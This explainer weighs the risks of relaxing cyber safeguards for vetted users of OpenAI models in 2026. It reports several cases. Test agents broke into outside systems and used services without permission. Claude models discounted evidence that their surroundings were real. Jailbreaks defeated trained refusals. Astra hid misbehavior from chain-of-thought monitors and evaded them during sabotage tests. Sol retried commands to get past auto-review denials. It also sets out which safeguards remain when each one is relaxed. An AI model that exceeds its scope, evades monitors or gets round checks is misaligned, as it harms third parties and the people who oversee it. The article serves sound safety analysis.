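In July 2026, OpenAI agents in the company's test environments broke into Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI has said that hard ExploitGym problems were central to the incident and that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. In its August announcement of that model, OpenAI didn't specify which safeguards were off during the break-in, so the announcement gives no basis for blaming a disabled classifier. The company's response suggests that containment was a large part of the problem. It tightened controls on training and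 evaluations, and later added stricter isolation and monitoring for every Astra run that uses tools.

On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported an incident at UK AISI, which had disabled the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its underlying skill. The institute had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and several they couldn't, but didn't cover how they could use the internet. Models exceeded the scope in 19 events. Two involved Sol, which used outside accounts and services without permission, and models from another lab caused the rest.

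This configuration closely resembles a vetted tier. Within two weeks, OpenAI was offering Daybreak Blue customers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level guardrails. Blue adds identity checks and account monitoring, but these are better suited to detecting a dishonest customer than to containing an honest customer's agent. UK AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour. A company with a small security team might take longer. However, nobody can calculate a violation rate from two events without knowing the number of runs.

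A misconfigured test environment caused the incident at Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI. The testers told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but they did. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. OpenAI says the test used a reduced-safeguard configuration but doesn't list which safeguards were off. A model trained to stay in scope could have made the same error, because the name it was told to attack was in scope.

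Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Its September 2026 post, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes how a misconfiguration had connected models to the internet even though testers had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

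In all of these evaluations, models were told to attack something, so the results provide little evidence about a vetted analyst who is reading malware. They are much more relevant to penetration testing, where a misspelled address or a forgotten network connection can turn an authorized attack into an illegal one. The people harmed in such cases, like the owner of the website in Irregular's test, had not agreed to take part.

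### Outside evaluations of permissive models

OpenAI has given at least one permissive variant to government testers. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received GPT-5.4-Cyber in April to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. The announcement came before any results.

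UK AISI's published work on GPT-5.5, the next general model, measured its cyber skills. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks, including reverse engineering and exploitation, at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks on average, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. It failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, as every model had until then. These results show what an attacker might do with the model if nothing stopped them, but they don't measure how hard it would be to get forbidden help from an approved account.

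Irregular's results help separate the risk of a variant from the risk of its base model. On an earlier version of the firm's FrontierCyber test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also gives an average success rate of 59% on long attack scenarios, up from Sol's 27%. The firm found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra, except for stronger results on long multistep tasks. Most of the improvement over Sol therefore came with the new general model. A thief who stole access to GPT-6 Cyber would benefit mainly from its fewer refusals, along with some extra skill at sustained attacks.

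To test the remaining safeguards, evaluators would use an approved account to try to get help with banned work, such as ransomware, and measure how long the developer took to notice. They could repeat the test in each tier.

### What still stands after each change

The remaining protection depends on which lever the developer has used.

| Change for vetted users | What still limits misuse | What still limits scope violations |
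|---|---|---|
| Classifier switched off | Trained refusals, account security, monitoring | The model's restraint, the customer's isolation of the agent |
| Different action for one category | Blocks on banned categories, as well as everything in the first row | The same as in the first row |
| Less-refusing variant | Any remaining classifier, account security, monitoring | Scope training, if the developer did any, and isolation |
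| Constrained product | The user never directs the model | The product's limits on what the model can reach |
| Larger usage allowance | Every existing safeguard | Every existing safeguard, though more runs bring more chances of a violation |

With the classifier off, the developer relies on trained refusals, which are stronger in some models than in others. A thief using OpenAI's test jailbreaks, which attacker models wrote specifically to defeat OpenAI's models, would have got past Sol's refusals 41% of the time and Astra's 8.5% of the time.

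Account security and monitoring matter most when a model variant refuses fewer requests. OpenAI tightened both for GPT-6 Cyber. By default, API requests must come from networks that the company has approved, so a stolen key is of little use on other networks. Officials also told reporters that OpenAI had added identity requirements, more frequent check-ins on high-risk requests, and extra monitoring for rule-breaking. OpenAI also lists blocking high-risk activity among the model's protections, so the model evidently still has some filter.

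OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehavior in its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. Astra could also sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. GPT-6 Cyber is built on Astra and may share this weakness. The weakness makes monitoring less dependable, but it matters more for scope violations than for misuse, because the monitors can still read a thief's requests.

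It also reduces defenders' privacy. In late October, OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers objected that their work might train a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

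OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak users of Codex to turn on auto-review, a safeguard in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. In OpenAI's tests, Sol tried to get around a denial 5% of the time, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. Auto-review reduces scope violations and hinders defenders little, because it doesn't make the first model refuse more security questions.

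### Whether the benefit justifies the risk

OpenAI's main argument for accepting these risks is that attackers will get similar abilities anyway, so defenders should have them first. In July, OpenAI added that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, wide access helps defenders more than attackers, at least for a while. Later results give the argument some support. An early search of Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of them, which also protect people who will never apply to a vetted program.

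The Firefox search is better evidence for using such models than for giving others access to them, because OpenAI or a few close partners could run similar searches and send maintainers the results. They couldn't do the same for a bank's private network or an ongoing investigation, which is the strongest reason to give defenders direct access.

The argument from July also soon became outdated. In a laboratory test before Astra's September release, OpenAI gave the model a hardened browser to attack, with experts who supervised but offered no ideas. Astra found unknown flaws and built a working exploit chain in 29 hours, then adapted the chain to the browser's official release in another 12. A model that can do this no longer has much of the imbalance that favored defenders. Maintainers still need time to write and distribute patches, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

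The two sides disagree mostly about rare disasters. If 10,000 approved users each gained $20,000 a year from relaxed safeguards, the total gain would be $200 million a year. The risk of a single attack costing $5 billion would outweigh that gain, on average, if relaxed access raised the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 4 percentage points. Nobody has measured this added chance. It includes only attacks that wouldn't have happened without relaxed access, so it shrinks as comparable models become available elsewhere and grows when a new model is well ahead of the rest.

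The case for relaxing safeguards is therefore strongest for work such as malware analysis, where a thief gains little, and weakest for permissive variants that attack live systems. The risk from those variants also depends on which one people get. In November, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer but limited GPT-6 Cyber to a selected group, with wider access to follow within weeks. Until then, most Red customers had only GPT-5.6-Cyber. It is less skilled, which limits the damage a thief can do, but it attacked off-limits systems nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6 Cyber in OpenAI's test.
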